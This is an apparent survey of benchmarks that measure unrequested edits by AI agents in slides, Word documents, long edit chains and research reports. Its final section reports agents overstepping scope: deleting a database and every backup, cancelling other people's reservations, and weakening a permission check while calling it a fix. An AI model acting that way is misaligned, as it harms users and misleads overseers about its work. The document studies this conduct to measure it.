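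Jang and colleagues limit this risk by having two other models score the same decks. On the 18 tasks where ACE revised its work, the judge that guided the revisions scored instruction following 0.94 points higher after the revisions, while the other two scored it only 0.61 and 0.56 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore seems real, although up to about a third of it may reflect the first judge's preferences.

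ACE's evaluation also doesn't remove the reference completely, because its visual-quality judge still receives the reference slides, though it no longer uses a style target. The list of changes leaves out differences of up to 1% in size and position. It also stops at 200 entries, so it could omit stray changes when an agent has heavily altered a large deck.

Which approach is better seems to depend on the task. A target deck is useful when the request has one correct result, as with correcting spelling mistakes. When the user asks for a better layout, comparing the edited deck with the original is fairer, but the judge needs clear instructions about what counts as an unrequested change.

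### How far the judges agree with people

To check PPTArena's judges, 25 experts scored edits from about a tenth of the benchmark without knowing which system had made them. The linear correlation between the experts' scores and the judges' was 0.72 for instruction following and 0.81 for visual quality. When Ofengenden and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same input, a majority of the runs agreed on 78% of examples for instruction following and 95% for visual quality. The instruction-following judge, which reads the list of changes and is more likely to catch an unrequested edit, is thus the less reliable of the two.

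Changing the judge can also change the ranking. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Google's Gemini CLI scored 2.07 for instruction following and ChatGPT scored 1.21. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Gemini CLI scored 1.92 and ChatGPT 1.97. PPTPilot came first both times, but ChatGPT went from 0.86 points behind Gemini CLI to 0.05 points ahead.

Access to the structural differences matters even more. The two judges gave PPTPilot an average of 2.36 for instruction following with the differences and 3.76 without them. Ofengenden and colleagues conclude that judges without this information are too lenient because they miss details. This is plausible because many edits are hard to see in a screenshot, but a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. Human experts gave PPTPilot an average of 3.86, which is closer to 3.76, although they scored a different set of cases. The correlations show that people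 and judges tend to rank edits similarly, but they could still disagree about how good the edits are.

In the InfoVis benchmark, the judge, GPT-4.1, compares two pictures and has no list of changes. If judges are lenient when they see only images, the benchmark's near-perfect scores may be too high.

Wang and colleagues asked experts to rank the outputs of five models on 32 editing tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 86.3% of pairs, the lowest agreement among the benchmark's four task types. This excludes the about 40% of possible pairs that either the experts or GPT-4.1 judged a tie. The experts ranked success, preservation and presentation quality separately, but the 86.3% combines all three, so GPT-4.1 could be noticeably better or worse at detecting extra changes than this figure suggests.

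For ACE, 26 people who were not design experts compared pairs of edited slides. The judge agreed with the majority in 80% of the 41 cases where both had a preference about instruction following. But the people often disagreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa between 0.20 and 0.29).

These people saw only images of the slides before and after the edit. Jang and colleagues left out two tasks, one to change a slide transition and one to change fonts, because the changes were imperceptible in the images. People couldn't have seen an unrequested change to a transition either. A judge's agreement with people who see only screenshots therefore can't show whether the judge handles invisible changes correctly.

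A more direct test would add one known extra change to each of several correct edits and measure how far the score falls, as Wu and Wu did with office files. Researchers could vary the extra change, from a reworded caption to a new photograph, to find out which changes the judge detects. This would also show how much a judge like ACE's deducts for an extra change when its scale doesn't specify the amount.

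### Finding the right element in a web page

To edit a web page, an agent has to find the right element in a long file of code. Jang and colleagues provide some evidence about this kind of editing in their comparison of ACE with Claude Code, which edited slide decks stored as web pages. Each deck was a single HTML file, typically 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long, which was too long for the agent to read in full. Its instructions were therefore to search for an element's identifier and read only the lines around it. It was also instructed to avoid any redesign the user hadn't requested and to keep untouched slides byte-for-byte identical.

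These instructions did not prevent every unrequested change. In one task, the user wanted only the negative cells of a table highlighted. Claude Code found the right table but coloured whole rows. ACE coloured exactly the negative cells, and PPTArena's agent left the table unchanged. If the table had five columns and each affected row had one negative number, only a fifth of the cells Claude Code coloured would be negative. It would still have perfect edit recall, because it highlighted every negative cell.

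The instructions also warn about accidental damage. In HTML, an element's styles can be written as a list separated by semicolons, and the last style may have no semicolon after it. If an agent adds "italic" to the end of such a list without adding the missing semicolon, the browser reads the new style and the one before it as a single invalid style and ignores both. The text doesn't become italic, and it may also lose its colour, which is an unrequested change.

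ACE and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 94 tasks, ACE scored 4.23 for instruction following and Claude Code scored 3.81. Their average visual quality did not clearly differ. The two agents used different file formats and tools, and only ACE received feedback from the judge, so the result doesn't show which agent made fewer unrequested changes.

ACE normally gives the model only the parts of a deck that seem relevant to the instruction. In a smaller experiment, on 16 tasks involving decks with several slides, Jang and colleagues gave it the whole deck instead. The instruction-following score fell from 4.38 to 3.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 4.62 to 4.25 for GPT-5.5, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 3.75. They suggest that a shorter input keeps the model focused on the part it has to edit. Given the whole deck, Claude and GPT may have changed slides they should have left alone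 or missed more of the requested edits. Either would lower the combined score.

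## Word documents: checking that everything else stayed the same

As with slides, screenshots of a document hide many of the changes an agent can make. *WordInferBench* gave GPT-5.5 images of pages before and after a formatting change and asked which of 81 listed properties differed. About 74% of the properties the model picked had changed, but it found only 35% of the changes and often missed line spacing and fonts. A program can do much better with Word files because they store content as objects with named properties. It can read these properties before and after an edit and list the ones that changed.

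### How one edit reaches other tables

A .docx file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, mostly in XML, a format that labels text with nested tags. One of these files contains the visible text, and others contain the styles, numbering and fonts (*Beyond the Editing Canvas*, 2026). A style is a named set of formatting that many parts of a document can share. When Word opens the document, it combines these files into objects such as paragraphs, tables and comments, and works out each object's properties. A word's Bold property is "true" whether someone made the word bold directly or its style is bold.

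Suppose a report has five tables with four columns each, whose header cells all use the Table Heading style. A user asks an agent to make the header of the second table bold. Only the Bold property of the text in that table's four header cells should change. One agent formats those four cells directly. Another makes the Table Heading style bold, which also changes the headers of the other four tables.

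| | Formats the cells directly | Edits the shared style |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting entries changed in the file | 4 | 1 |
| Header cells that become bold | 4 | 20 |
| Edit recall | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Edit precision | 4/4 | 4/20 = 0.2 |

Comparing the raw XML would make the second edit look smaller. To measure how the document changed, a program has to compare the values that Word computes.

### Separate scores for the target and the rest

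*WordInferBench* does this for 280 formatting tasks based on real Word documents from the web. For each task, the researchers picked one object, such as a table, a paragraph or a chart, and reset its formatting to the defaults. The agent has to restore the formatting without seeing the original. Every document contains at least one other object of the same type with the right formatting, which the agent can copy.

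Each task has three versions of the instruction. The descriptive version lists every property to change, and the referential version gives another object for the agent to match. The inferential version names only the object to fix, so the agent must work out the formatting from the rest of the document.

The target passes only if every property that had been reset is correct. A separate preservation check compares the content and formatting of the other objects with the original document and fails if there is any difference. The table shows the share of outputs that passed each check.

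| Agent | Target, descriptive | Target, referential | Target, inferential | Preservation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 45.4% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 89.0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code (GLM 5.2) | 31.4% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 90.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 41.4% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 55.7% |
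| Kimi CLI (Kimi K2.6) | 37.5% | 41.8% | 15.4% | 85.1% |
| People | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | not reported |

Success on the target was a poor predictor of whether the rest of the document stayed the same. GPT-5.5 restored the target more often than GLM 5.2 on average, but it failed the preservation check almost four times as often. Preservation was high in Claude Code with models from two companies and low in Codex with both of its models. The agent software or its usual way of editing may matter more than the model, but the results can't confirm this because no model ran in both programs.

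Some of these failures may be missing or broken files rather than stray edits. The preservation rates are calculated over all 280 tasks, so a file that is missing or that Word can't open presumably counts as a failure. For the tasks involving column widths, the six agents should have produced 198 files, but the evaluator could score only 174.

The paper does not report how many outputs passed both checks. For descriptive instructions, the pass rates for the two checks imply that Opus 4.6 passed both in somewhere between 55.0% and 62.9% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 in somewhere between 20.8% and 55.4%.

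Vaguer instructions did not consistently lead to more collateral changes. Between the descriptive and inferential versions of the instructions, preservation fell from 92.1% to 86.4% for Sonnet 4.6 but rose from 65.4% to 70.0% for GPT-5.5. Agents that don't know what to change may edit less, which would protect the rest of the document. Each run is a single edit, so the rates don't measure how damage builds up over many edits.

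As a human baseline, nine annotators did the same tasks in Word, with three attempting each version of each task. They restored the target completely in 42.5% of attempts, compared with 60.2% for Opus 4.6. The annotators and Opus 4.6 got about the same share of individual properties right (76.9% and 76.4%), but the annotators often overlooked one or two, which is enough to fail a task. Only target scores are available for the annotators, so it is unclear whether preserving everything else 90% of the time is better or worse than a person would do.

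### What else changed

The common preservation failures in *WordInferBench* were altered text, formatting that spread to unrelated objects, and changes to the structure of other objects. The paper gives no counts for these. Formatting could spread when an agent edits a shared style, for example, but the paper doesn't trace individual cases to a cause.

Some agents also unzipped the document, edited the XML and zipped it up again instead of making the change through Word. The software that rewrites the XML may rename labels that other parts of the file still refer to by their old names. Word may then refuse to open the file or silently discard changes.

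Neither score covers unrequested changes to the target itself, such as grey shading on a table header that the user only wanted bold.

### Over-generation or a clumsy method?

In the table example, the user asked for four bold cells and got 20. The 16 extra changes count as over-generation whatever the agent intended, but how to prevent them depends on why the agent made them. If it didn't realise other tables shared the style, it needs a better way to edit, such as a tool that reports how many places use a style before changing it. Clearer limits would help if the agent decided all the tables should match, although some users would want that.

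A preservation score can't distinguish these cases. In the list of changed properties, 16 cells with the same style and the same new value suggest a single change to that style. But an agent that deliberately made all the headers match would probably produce the same list.

Grouping changes by their source would at least make the count more informative, since the style edit is one mistake with 16 effects. It would also help with changes that have no effect yet. If an agent alters a style that nothing in the document uses, no object's formatting changes, so the preservation check would probably miss the edit. The user might not notice it until they add a new table.

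### Checks limited to each kind of edit

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reads the properties that Word computes, but checks only the parts of the document that a given edit might disturb. Of its 642 cases, 546 test a single operation, such as making a word bold, and 96 combine several. When the edit is to make a word bold, the checks can include the text and formatting of other words and the number of paragraphs. For an edit to a table, they can include the table's dimensions and the cells that should have stayed the same. A case passes only if every required check passes, both for the requested edit and for the content that should have been preserved.

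Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1% of the cases, and the other seven systems passed between 44.5% and 66.7%. Three people averaged 82.8%. All eight systems did worse on combined edits than on single ones. Opus 5 dropped only from 87.5% to 84.4%, while the people dropped from 85.2% to 69.4%.

Few of Opus 5's failures involved extra changes. Park and colleagues sorted its 59 valid but incorrect documents by type of error. Four had changes to the wrong target and one had an unrequested change, together less than 1% of the 642 cases. Most of the others had a wrong setting or the wrong underlying structure.

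This is much lower than the 9.4% of *WordInferBench* outputs in which the older Opus 4.6 failed to preserve everything else. The newer model may be more careful, but the benchmarks also differ. Park and colleagues built each document to contain only what the operation needs, which leaves little else to damage. For example, if a document has only one table, editing the shared style and formatting the header directly give the same visible result. They also gave each failure a single label, so a document with both a wrong setting and a stray change may be counted only under the wrong setting.

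### What DocOps calls destructive editing

*DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents 210 tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, including 37 that involve a single Word document. Each task has its own program, which checks that the finished file has the requested content and native structure, such as real heading styles, and that specified parts stayed the same. An agent passes a task only if the program accepts the file.

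The best system, Codex with GPT-5.5 and written guides to each file format, passed 67.1% of the tasks. On longer jobs within a single Word document, the average pass rate across systems was 20.3%.

Jiang and colleagues attribute many failures to "destructive editing", in which an agent completes a local edit but breaks things like formulas, styles, heading levels, bookmarks or protected content. The category is close to over-generation, but it also includes requested edits done badly, as when an agent made a PowerPoint table look right without correctly updating the table itself. It leaves out some unrequested changes, such as the loss of an object that should have stayed, which they classify as "long-term state tracking failure". The share of destructive edits is therefore not a rate of over-generation.

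To test the checking programs, Jiang and colleagues took 36 correct outputs and damaged something in each that the task required the agent to preserve. The programs detected 34 of the changes. This is reassuring about the protected parts, but it doesn't show how often the programs miss damage elsewhere. In a separate manual audit, one program accepted a presentation with its slides in the right order. The agent had also resized every slide, but nobody had listed slide size as something to check.

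### Differences that don't matter

A check that compares everything in two Word files can report differences even when the document is the same. For example, Word records when someone last saved the file, and other software may rename internal labels that readers never see.

Wu and Wu describe a possible false alarm of this kind. WorkBuddy, one of the three products they tested, failed the check on unrelated content in five of the ten simplest Word tasks. Its operator attributed the failures to renumbered style identifiers, the internal labels that connect text to its style. If the renumbering was consistent, the documents would look and behave the same. But the logs do not include the identifiers, and three of the five files also failed the check on the requested edit, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

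On Wu and Wu's hardest tasks, Codex delivered 49 complete sets of files, and all 49 failed the check that document text outside the target stayed the same. The agent may have altered text every time, or the check may have been too strict about some of the changes. Wu and Wu caution that these failures do not show how much of a document changed or how serious the changes were.

The benchmarks use different methods to avoid penalizing harmless differences. *WordInferBench* has Word open both files, reads the computed values with the same program, and converts them to standard units and names, so bold text counts as bold whether it comes from a style or from direct formatting. Park and colleagues allow small differences in position and ignore properties that a case does not list. Jiang and colleagues avoid comparing whole files, but one of their programs still rejected a document in which the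 agent had correctly removed a blank page, because the file did not store page breaks in the way the program required.

Park and colleagues also compared several methods with the majority verdict of three people on 258 documents that agents had edited.

| Method | Bad edits accepted | Good edits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Property checks | 5 of 91 | 28 of 167 |
| Word's own document comparison | 2 of 91 | 100 of 167 |
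| An agent judge using GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 91 | 20 of 167 |
| Screenshot similarity of at least 0.99 | 41 of 91 | 27 of 167 |

Word's comparison tool let through the fewest bad edits but rejected most of the good ones. It reported every edited SmartArt diagram as one deleted shape and one new shape, even when the edit was correct. The property checks were much better but still rejected about one good edit in six, so the pass rates above may be somewhat too low.

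A simple control would be to open each document in Word, save it without editing and run the preservation check. Any difference the check found would be noise. *WordInferBench* does not seem to report such a test, though the results would help explain why Codex's preservation scores are so low.

### Counting how much changed

In *What to Format and How*, Rao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a rate for 500 Word formatting tasks rather than a pass-or-fail verdict, which would hide how much changed. Their "Hallucination Formatting Rate" is the proportion of formatting changes outside the intended scope. With GPT-5, their method got 72.5% of the required formatting right and had a rate of 3.44%. An existing Word-editing tool had a lower rate, 0.43%, but got only 4.5% of the formatting right. Rao and colleagues attribute the higher rate to models extending a change to neighbouring elements while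 trying to meet the request.

The rate of stray changes probably isn't one minus edit precision, although its definition sounds like it. One agent got 0.03% of the required formatting right, yet its rate was only 7.24%. Either the agent mostly found the right elements and gave them the wrong formatting, or the rate's denominator is larger than the number of changes the agent made.

A rate still doesn't measure how serious a change is. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deducts points for unintended damage that leaves the user with more to repair. By that standard, the 16 extra bold headers would be a minor problem, because the user could fix them all by changing the style back. Sixteen reworded sentences would be harder to repair, since the user would have to find each one and recover the original text.

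## Long editing sessions: how small unrequested changes add up

The Word benchmarks check what a single edit does to the rest of a document, but people often ask for many edits to the same file. Suppose each edit leaves 98.5% of the still-intact content unharmed. After two edits, 97% (0.985²) is intact, and after 20 edits, about 74% (0.985²⁰) is. A reviewer might accept each edit, yet about a quarter of the document would be wrong by the end.

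### DELEGATE-52 and its round trips

Microsoft researchers released the DELEGATE-52 benchmark in April 2026 to measure damage over a chain of edits. It covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation, with about six sets of files for each. Most of the documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

The benchmark needs no reference edits because every instruction comes with a second one that reverses it. For example, the first might ask the model to split a ledger into one file per expense category, and the second to merge the files in the original order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. A full chain has ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and rotates through five to ten different edits. Each interaction is a new session, so the model sees the current files but not the original. It also sees distractor files, which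 cover related topics but are irrelevant to the edit.

If s₀ is the original document, M is the model, and fᵢ and bᵢ are the forward and backward instructions in round trip i, then:

sᵢ = M(M(sᵢ₋₁, fᵢ), bᵢ)

score after 2i interactions = sim(s₀, sᵢ)

The similarity score, sim, runs from 0 to 1. Each domain has its own program that calculates the score by splitting the document into parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, and comparing them with the original. The formulas differ, but each had to give a score no higher than 1 − K/N when K of a document's N parts are missing. A ledger that comes back with 90 of its 100 entries therefore scores at most 0.9. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* explains that the programs check for changes in meaning and ignore superficial differences in formatting or style.

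### How much the models damaged

The researchers tested 19 models. The three leading models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost or altered an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. Microsoft puts this figure at 19% to 34% for strong models, but at less than 1% for Python code.

There don't seem to be any published results for newer models. They probably do better, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, with only 16 months between the tested versions.

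The researchers also varied the conditions. These are the scores for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setup | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| 1,000-token documents | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 10,000-token documents | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The last two rows come from a separate experiment on five domains without distractor files, so they are comparable only with each other. The effect of document size grew from 7 points after one round trip to more than 31 points after ten. Distractor files had little effect at first but lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 6 points by the end. A test of one or two edits would underestimate both effects.

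More surprisingly, all four models tested with tools scored about 3 to 9 points lower than they did without them. In the standard setup, the model writes out a complete new version of the files. With tools, it can also run Python code, so it could use a short script to change one field without touching anything else. Microsoft cautions that this was a simplified agent and that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work, but it gives no scores for such systems.

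Images fared much worse. In a small test with six photographs, nine image models were prompted to change as little as possible beyond the request. Even the best model scored about 30% after 20 interactions, though this score measures visual similarity and isn't comparable with the text scores.

### Why a steady loss is the wrong picture

The researchers extended some chains to 100 interactions. The table compares GPT-5.4's scores with what a steady loss of 1.5% per interaction would produce.

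| Interactions | Steady 1.5% loss | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.0% | 79.7% |
| 20 | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 66.2% |
| 100 | 22.1% | 58.7% |

The two agree at 20 interactions, but GPT-5.4 did more damage early on and much less later. Repetition probably explains part of this, because the longer chains reused the same edits. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% after repeating a single edit and its reversal ten times, but 66.9% after varied edits on the same documents. Each new kind of edit seems to introduce new kinds of mistakes, so the damage may not slow down as much for someone who keeps asking for different changes.

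Repeatedly relaying text through a model need not damage it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), strong models relayed information through six steps with instructions to keep it accurate, and at least 97.3% of it remained recoverable. The paper concludes that severe loss requires either a weak model or steps that transform the content, as DELEGATE-52's edits do.

The steady-loss model is also wrong about individual documents. The researchers call a round trip a critical failure if the score falls by at least 10 points. For GPT-5.4, these failures accounted for 81% of the points lost, but 45% of its chains had none. Critical failures lowered the score by an average of 26.4 points across all chains, or about 48 points in the chains that had any. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with critical failures in only 38% of its chains, but those chains still lost an average of about 50 points to them.

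Few documents therefore scored near the average of 72%. Many had little damage, while others lost around half their content, though scores sometimes recovered a little in later rounds. This unevenness makes spot checks unreliable. Only 14% of GPT-5.4's chains had a critical failure in the first round trip, so a user who carefully checked the first few edits would often find nothing wrong and might stop checking.

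### Corrupted content and extra changes

DELEGATE-52 measures how well models preserve content over many edits, so its scores don't isolate over-generation. A score falls if the model makes an unrequested change, but also if it carries out the requested edit badly or fails to reverse it. GPT-5.4 reviewed 12,409 of the individual edits and judged that the model had attempted all or part of the instruction in 94% of them, and in 82% of those from the lowest-scoring round trips. Most of the damage therefore happened while models were trying to follow the instruction, and the scores don't show that models deliberately added anything extra.

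The benchmark can also miss over-generation. If a model adds a summary while splitting the ledger and removes it while merging the files, the final score doesn't change. Rewording descriptions without changing their meaning may not lower the score either.

To separate deletion from corruption, the researchers compared the number of parts in each document before and after a round trip. They counted missing parts as deletion and the rest of the lost score as corruption. For example, if a ledger with 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 0.85, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for 0.10. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano. It made up only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so most of their damage was to content that remained.

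This split has no separate category for additions. If a model drops five ledger entries and invents five others, the count stays at 100 and all the damage counts as corruption. In a second analysis, which labelled individual failures, 35% were deletions. The other 65% grouped invented and duplicated content with reordering, arithmetic errors, skipped reversals and other problems, so it does not show how common additions were.

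Jiang and colleagues found a related problem, state-tracking failures, in office files. In one PDF task, each page edit looked reasonable, but the final file contained outdated or misplaced pieces.

Corruption is harder to notice than deletion because the document doesn't get shorter. Another model may also miss it. Among final documents similar in length to the originals, GPT-5.4's ratings of how well they matched the originals had a Spearman correlation of only 0.47 with the benchmark's scores. Model judges tended to score damaged documents too high because they still looked much like the originals.

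Extra changes can make harmful ones harder to catch. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gave four model judges the same meaning-changing edit, once on its own and once inside a broader rewrite. The judges wrongly approved it 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the rewrite, depending on the model. DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved the rewrite that contained it, mentioning the change in its explanation and calling it minor. A checklist reduced wrong approvals of the rewrites by 24 to 76 points. These results are for model judges, but a person reading a long diff could plausibly make the same mistake.

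### Research agents that revise their own reports

In DELEGATE-52, every edit has an exact reversal. Requests to revise a report are usually looser. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each agent wrote a report and then revised it in response to one of three kinds of feedback:

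- Content feedback asked for something the report lacked, such as a section on how small, high-quality datasets can match larger ones.
- Format feedback asked for a change in presentation, such as a glossary or bold key terms, and did not call for any change in content.
- Self-reflection feedback only told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

Every research question came with a list of points that experts thought a good report should cover. GPT-4.1-mini scored each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered, before and after the revision. For content feedback, the incorporation rate is the share of requested points that the new report fully covers, which is close to edit recall. The break rate is the share of previously covered points whose score went down. If a report covered 20 points and the agent fully added the one requested point but dropped three of the original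 20 and weakened a fourth, the incorporation rate would be 100% (1/1) and the break rate 20% (4/20).

| Agent | Incorporation, content feedback | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
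| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents did nearly everything the feedback asked for but damaged a large part of the existing content. The results for format feedback are the clearest evidence of unrequested change, since that feedback gave no reason to lose content. In one case, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, and the revised article left out a paragraph.

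The vaguest feedback did the least damage. Chen and colleagues suggest that specific requests prompt more aggressive editing. However, break rates fell when one message asked for several additions at once, so sending requests together may be safer than sending them one at a time.

The break rate probably understates over-generation because it counts only lost coverage, not rewording or additions. Two of the researchers checked 30 points the judge had marked as broken and agreed with about 96% of its scores. They didn't check points marked as intact, so the judge may have missed some losses.

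Chen and colleagues also ran up to three rounds of revision on 75 of the questions, using content feedback. In the last round, agents still broke around 20% to 30% of the points they had previously covered. They also undid earlier fixes. Perplexity's agent had satisfied 90% of the requests made up to that point after its first revision, but only 66% after its third, although the earlier feedback was still in its input.

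*EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) found a similar decline when models revised interactive interfaces. Pass rates were about the same for the first two requests, then fell to 39.4% for the third and 35.1% for the fourth. To pass, a model had to make the new change and keep earlier behaviour working, so these rates don't show which of the two failed.

The research agents are also fairly old. Chen and colleagues tested the stronger o3-deep-research on ten questions, and its break rate was 19.1% with content feedback and 8.4% with format feedback. Ten questions are too few for a reliable comparison, but the results suggest that a stronger model reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

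### An explicit list of edits

Chen and colleagues then tested whether more precise instructions would protect the rest of the report. GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a list of edits, each marked as a deletion, insertion or modification. Each edit named a section and, for changes to existing text, quoted a short phrase to show where to make the change. The instructions told the agent to apply only the listed edits and not to rewrite whole sections.

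They also tried handing the revision to a separate model, Qwen3-30B, which could search the web. It received the original feedback and an instruction to leave other parts of the report alone. The table shows the break rates.

| Agent and feedback | Feedback alone | List of edits | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, content | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |
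| OpenAI Deep Research, format | 19.1% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| DR Tulu, format | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.6% |

With content feedback, the list cut the break rate by almost half, and the agents still made as many of the requested changes as before. It helped much less with format feedback, perhaps because a request such as bolding key terms affects the whole report. The experiment introduced the list and the ban on other edits together, so it can't show which helped more.

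Even with the list, the agent had to write out the entire report again, so it could alter any sentence. This may be why about one covered point in seven still got worse after content feedback. OpenAI Deep Research's citations were least reliable in the reports that kept the most content. The share of its cited claims supported by their sources fell by 22 points after content feedback alone, by 26 with the list of edits, and by 30 with the separate model.

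## Changes to files and settings the user never mentioned

Most of the extra edits described so far were in the file or project the user had asked an agent to change. An agent that can run commands on a computer can also change things that have little to do with the request, such as other files, security settings and databases. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes an agent that hit a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and every backup. It also describes an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

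Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Gen, a benchmark of 500 scenarios, to estimate how often agents overstep like this. In May 2026 they published results from about 7,500 runs with four agent products.

### How the benchmark detects a violation

Each scenario combines a harmless request with a small set of files and at least one opportunity to go beyond the request. In one, the user says a test of an admin page is failing with the message "unauthorized" and asks the agent to make the test pass. Claude Code rewrote the permission-checking function to let everyone through, then described this as a fix.

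An unauthorised action counts as a scope violation only if it changed something or read sensitive data. Merely proposing one doesn't count. The rule about reading matters in a scenario where the user asked for a service to go live on a test server, and the agent searched the command history for an old database password and copied it into a configuration file.

For each scenario, Qu and colleagues wrote rules they call trap predicates, such as "the agent deleted the old database script". A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one rule, so the verdict doesn't depend on the number of violations. A small program records what the agent does by intercepting 31 commands, including those that delete, move or download files. The agent's built-in tools bypass those commands, so the researchers get the edits made with them from the agent's own event log. They also compare all the files before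 and after the run. A program applies the rules to this record, so anyone can rescore a run without repeating it, but the program can't flag violations that no rule covers.

The scenarios come from 101 originals, each with five automatically generated variants. For each of the 505 candidates, a program checked that an agent could finish the task without triggering a rule. It also compared three scripted ways of doing the task. In a folder-tidying task, for example, the cautious script deletes only temporary files and triggers no rules. The moderate script also deletes an old database script and triggers one rule, while the aggressive script deletes two whole folders and triggers two rules. A candidate qualifies only if the aggressive script triggers every rule that the cautious one does and at least one more.

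This check is meant to ensure that a scenario can distinguish careful agents from careless ones, but it rejected no candidates. Only five were removed, all as duplicates, which left 500. Scripts are also a weak substitute for real agents. In a repeat of the experiment, four of the 24 types of violation never occurred in any product, so the 62 scenarios of those types could not distinguish between agents.

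### Rates in four products

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI violated the scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The rate for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, was 0.2% to 4.5%. Three models ran in all four products:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
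| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The software around a model clearly affects its violation rate, since every model had its lowest rate in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other software, so it did not avoid violations by doing less.

The 27.7% may be unreliable because Qu and colleagues report inconsistent figures for that combination: 14 critical violations in total, but at least one in 8.8% of the runs, which would be 44 of 500. Without this combination, the highest rate is 16.9%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI.

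The reason for OpenHands's low rate is also uncertain. Qu and colleagues attribute it to the product's practice of asking before it continues, but they switched off confirmation prompts in all four products, including OpenHands's own confirmation mode. The agent may still have stopped to ask in its messages, or something else in its default instructions may have made it more careful. In the repeat experiment, however, OpenHands overstepped in 20% of runs on clean-up tasks, compared with 8% for Claude Code. In one of those runs, it deleted a file marked "do not delete".

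Two people checked the program's verdicts on 50 runs. The kappa of 0.73 in the paper's abstract measures their agreement with each other, not with the program. The program had flagged 25 of the runs, and they judged 19 of these to be real violations, a precision of 0.76. If the precision were the same across all the runs, a reported rate of 12.8% would really be about 9.7%.

Many of the false alarms involved race conditions, in which something changes between an agent's check and its action. In some of these scenarios, the rule fired only because the record of the files after the run was empty. Race conditions also had the highest violation rate of any scenario type in Claude Code, at 73%, and accounted for 11 of its 62 violations in the repeat experiment.

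The perfect recall that Qu and colleagues report is weak evidence that the rules catch every violation. The annotators found no violation that the program had missed, but they saw only the start of the prompt, the program's verdict and the rules that had fired. Without the full record of the agent's actions, they had little chance of finding one.

### Stating the scope in the prompt

While building the benchmark, Qu and colleagues found that the results depended on whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. They made two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one had a block of text headed "Scope of consent". Removing this block raised the violation rate of Claude Code running GLM-4.6 from zero to 17.1% (13 of the 76 scenarios). The rate rose from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

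Qu and colleagues treat this as a measurement problem. If the prompt states that the agent may delete only temporary files, the agent doesn't have to work out that an old password file might be important. A zero rate of unrequested changes then shows that the agent can follow a stated limit, but not whether it would have recognised the limit by itself.

The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where about a third of the scenarios state no limits, a third have a hint in a README file, and a third state what is off limits. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4%, 12.2% and 11.8% of these scenarios respectively, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers had picked the 76 pairs by hand and regard the 17-point difference as an upper bound. Results on that smaller set were also unstable. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the scope block was 21.1% in the original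 runs and 6.6% when the researchers repeated them.

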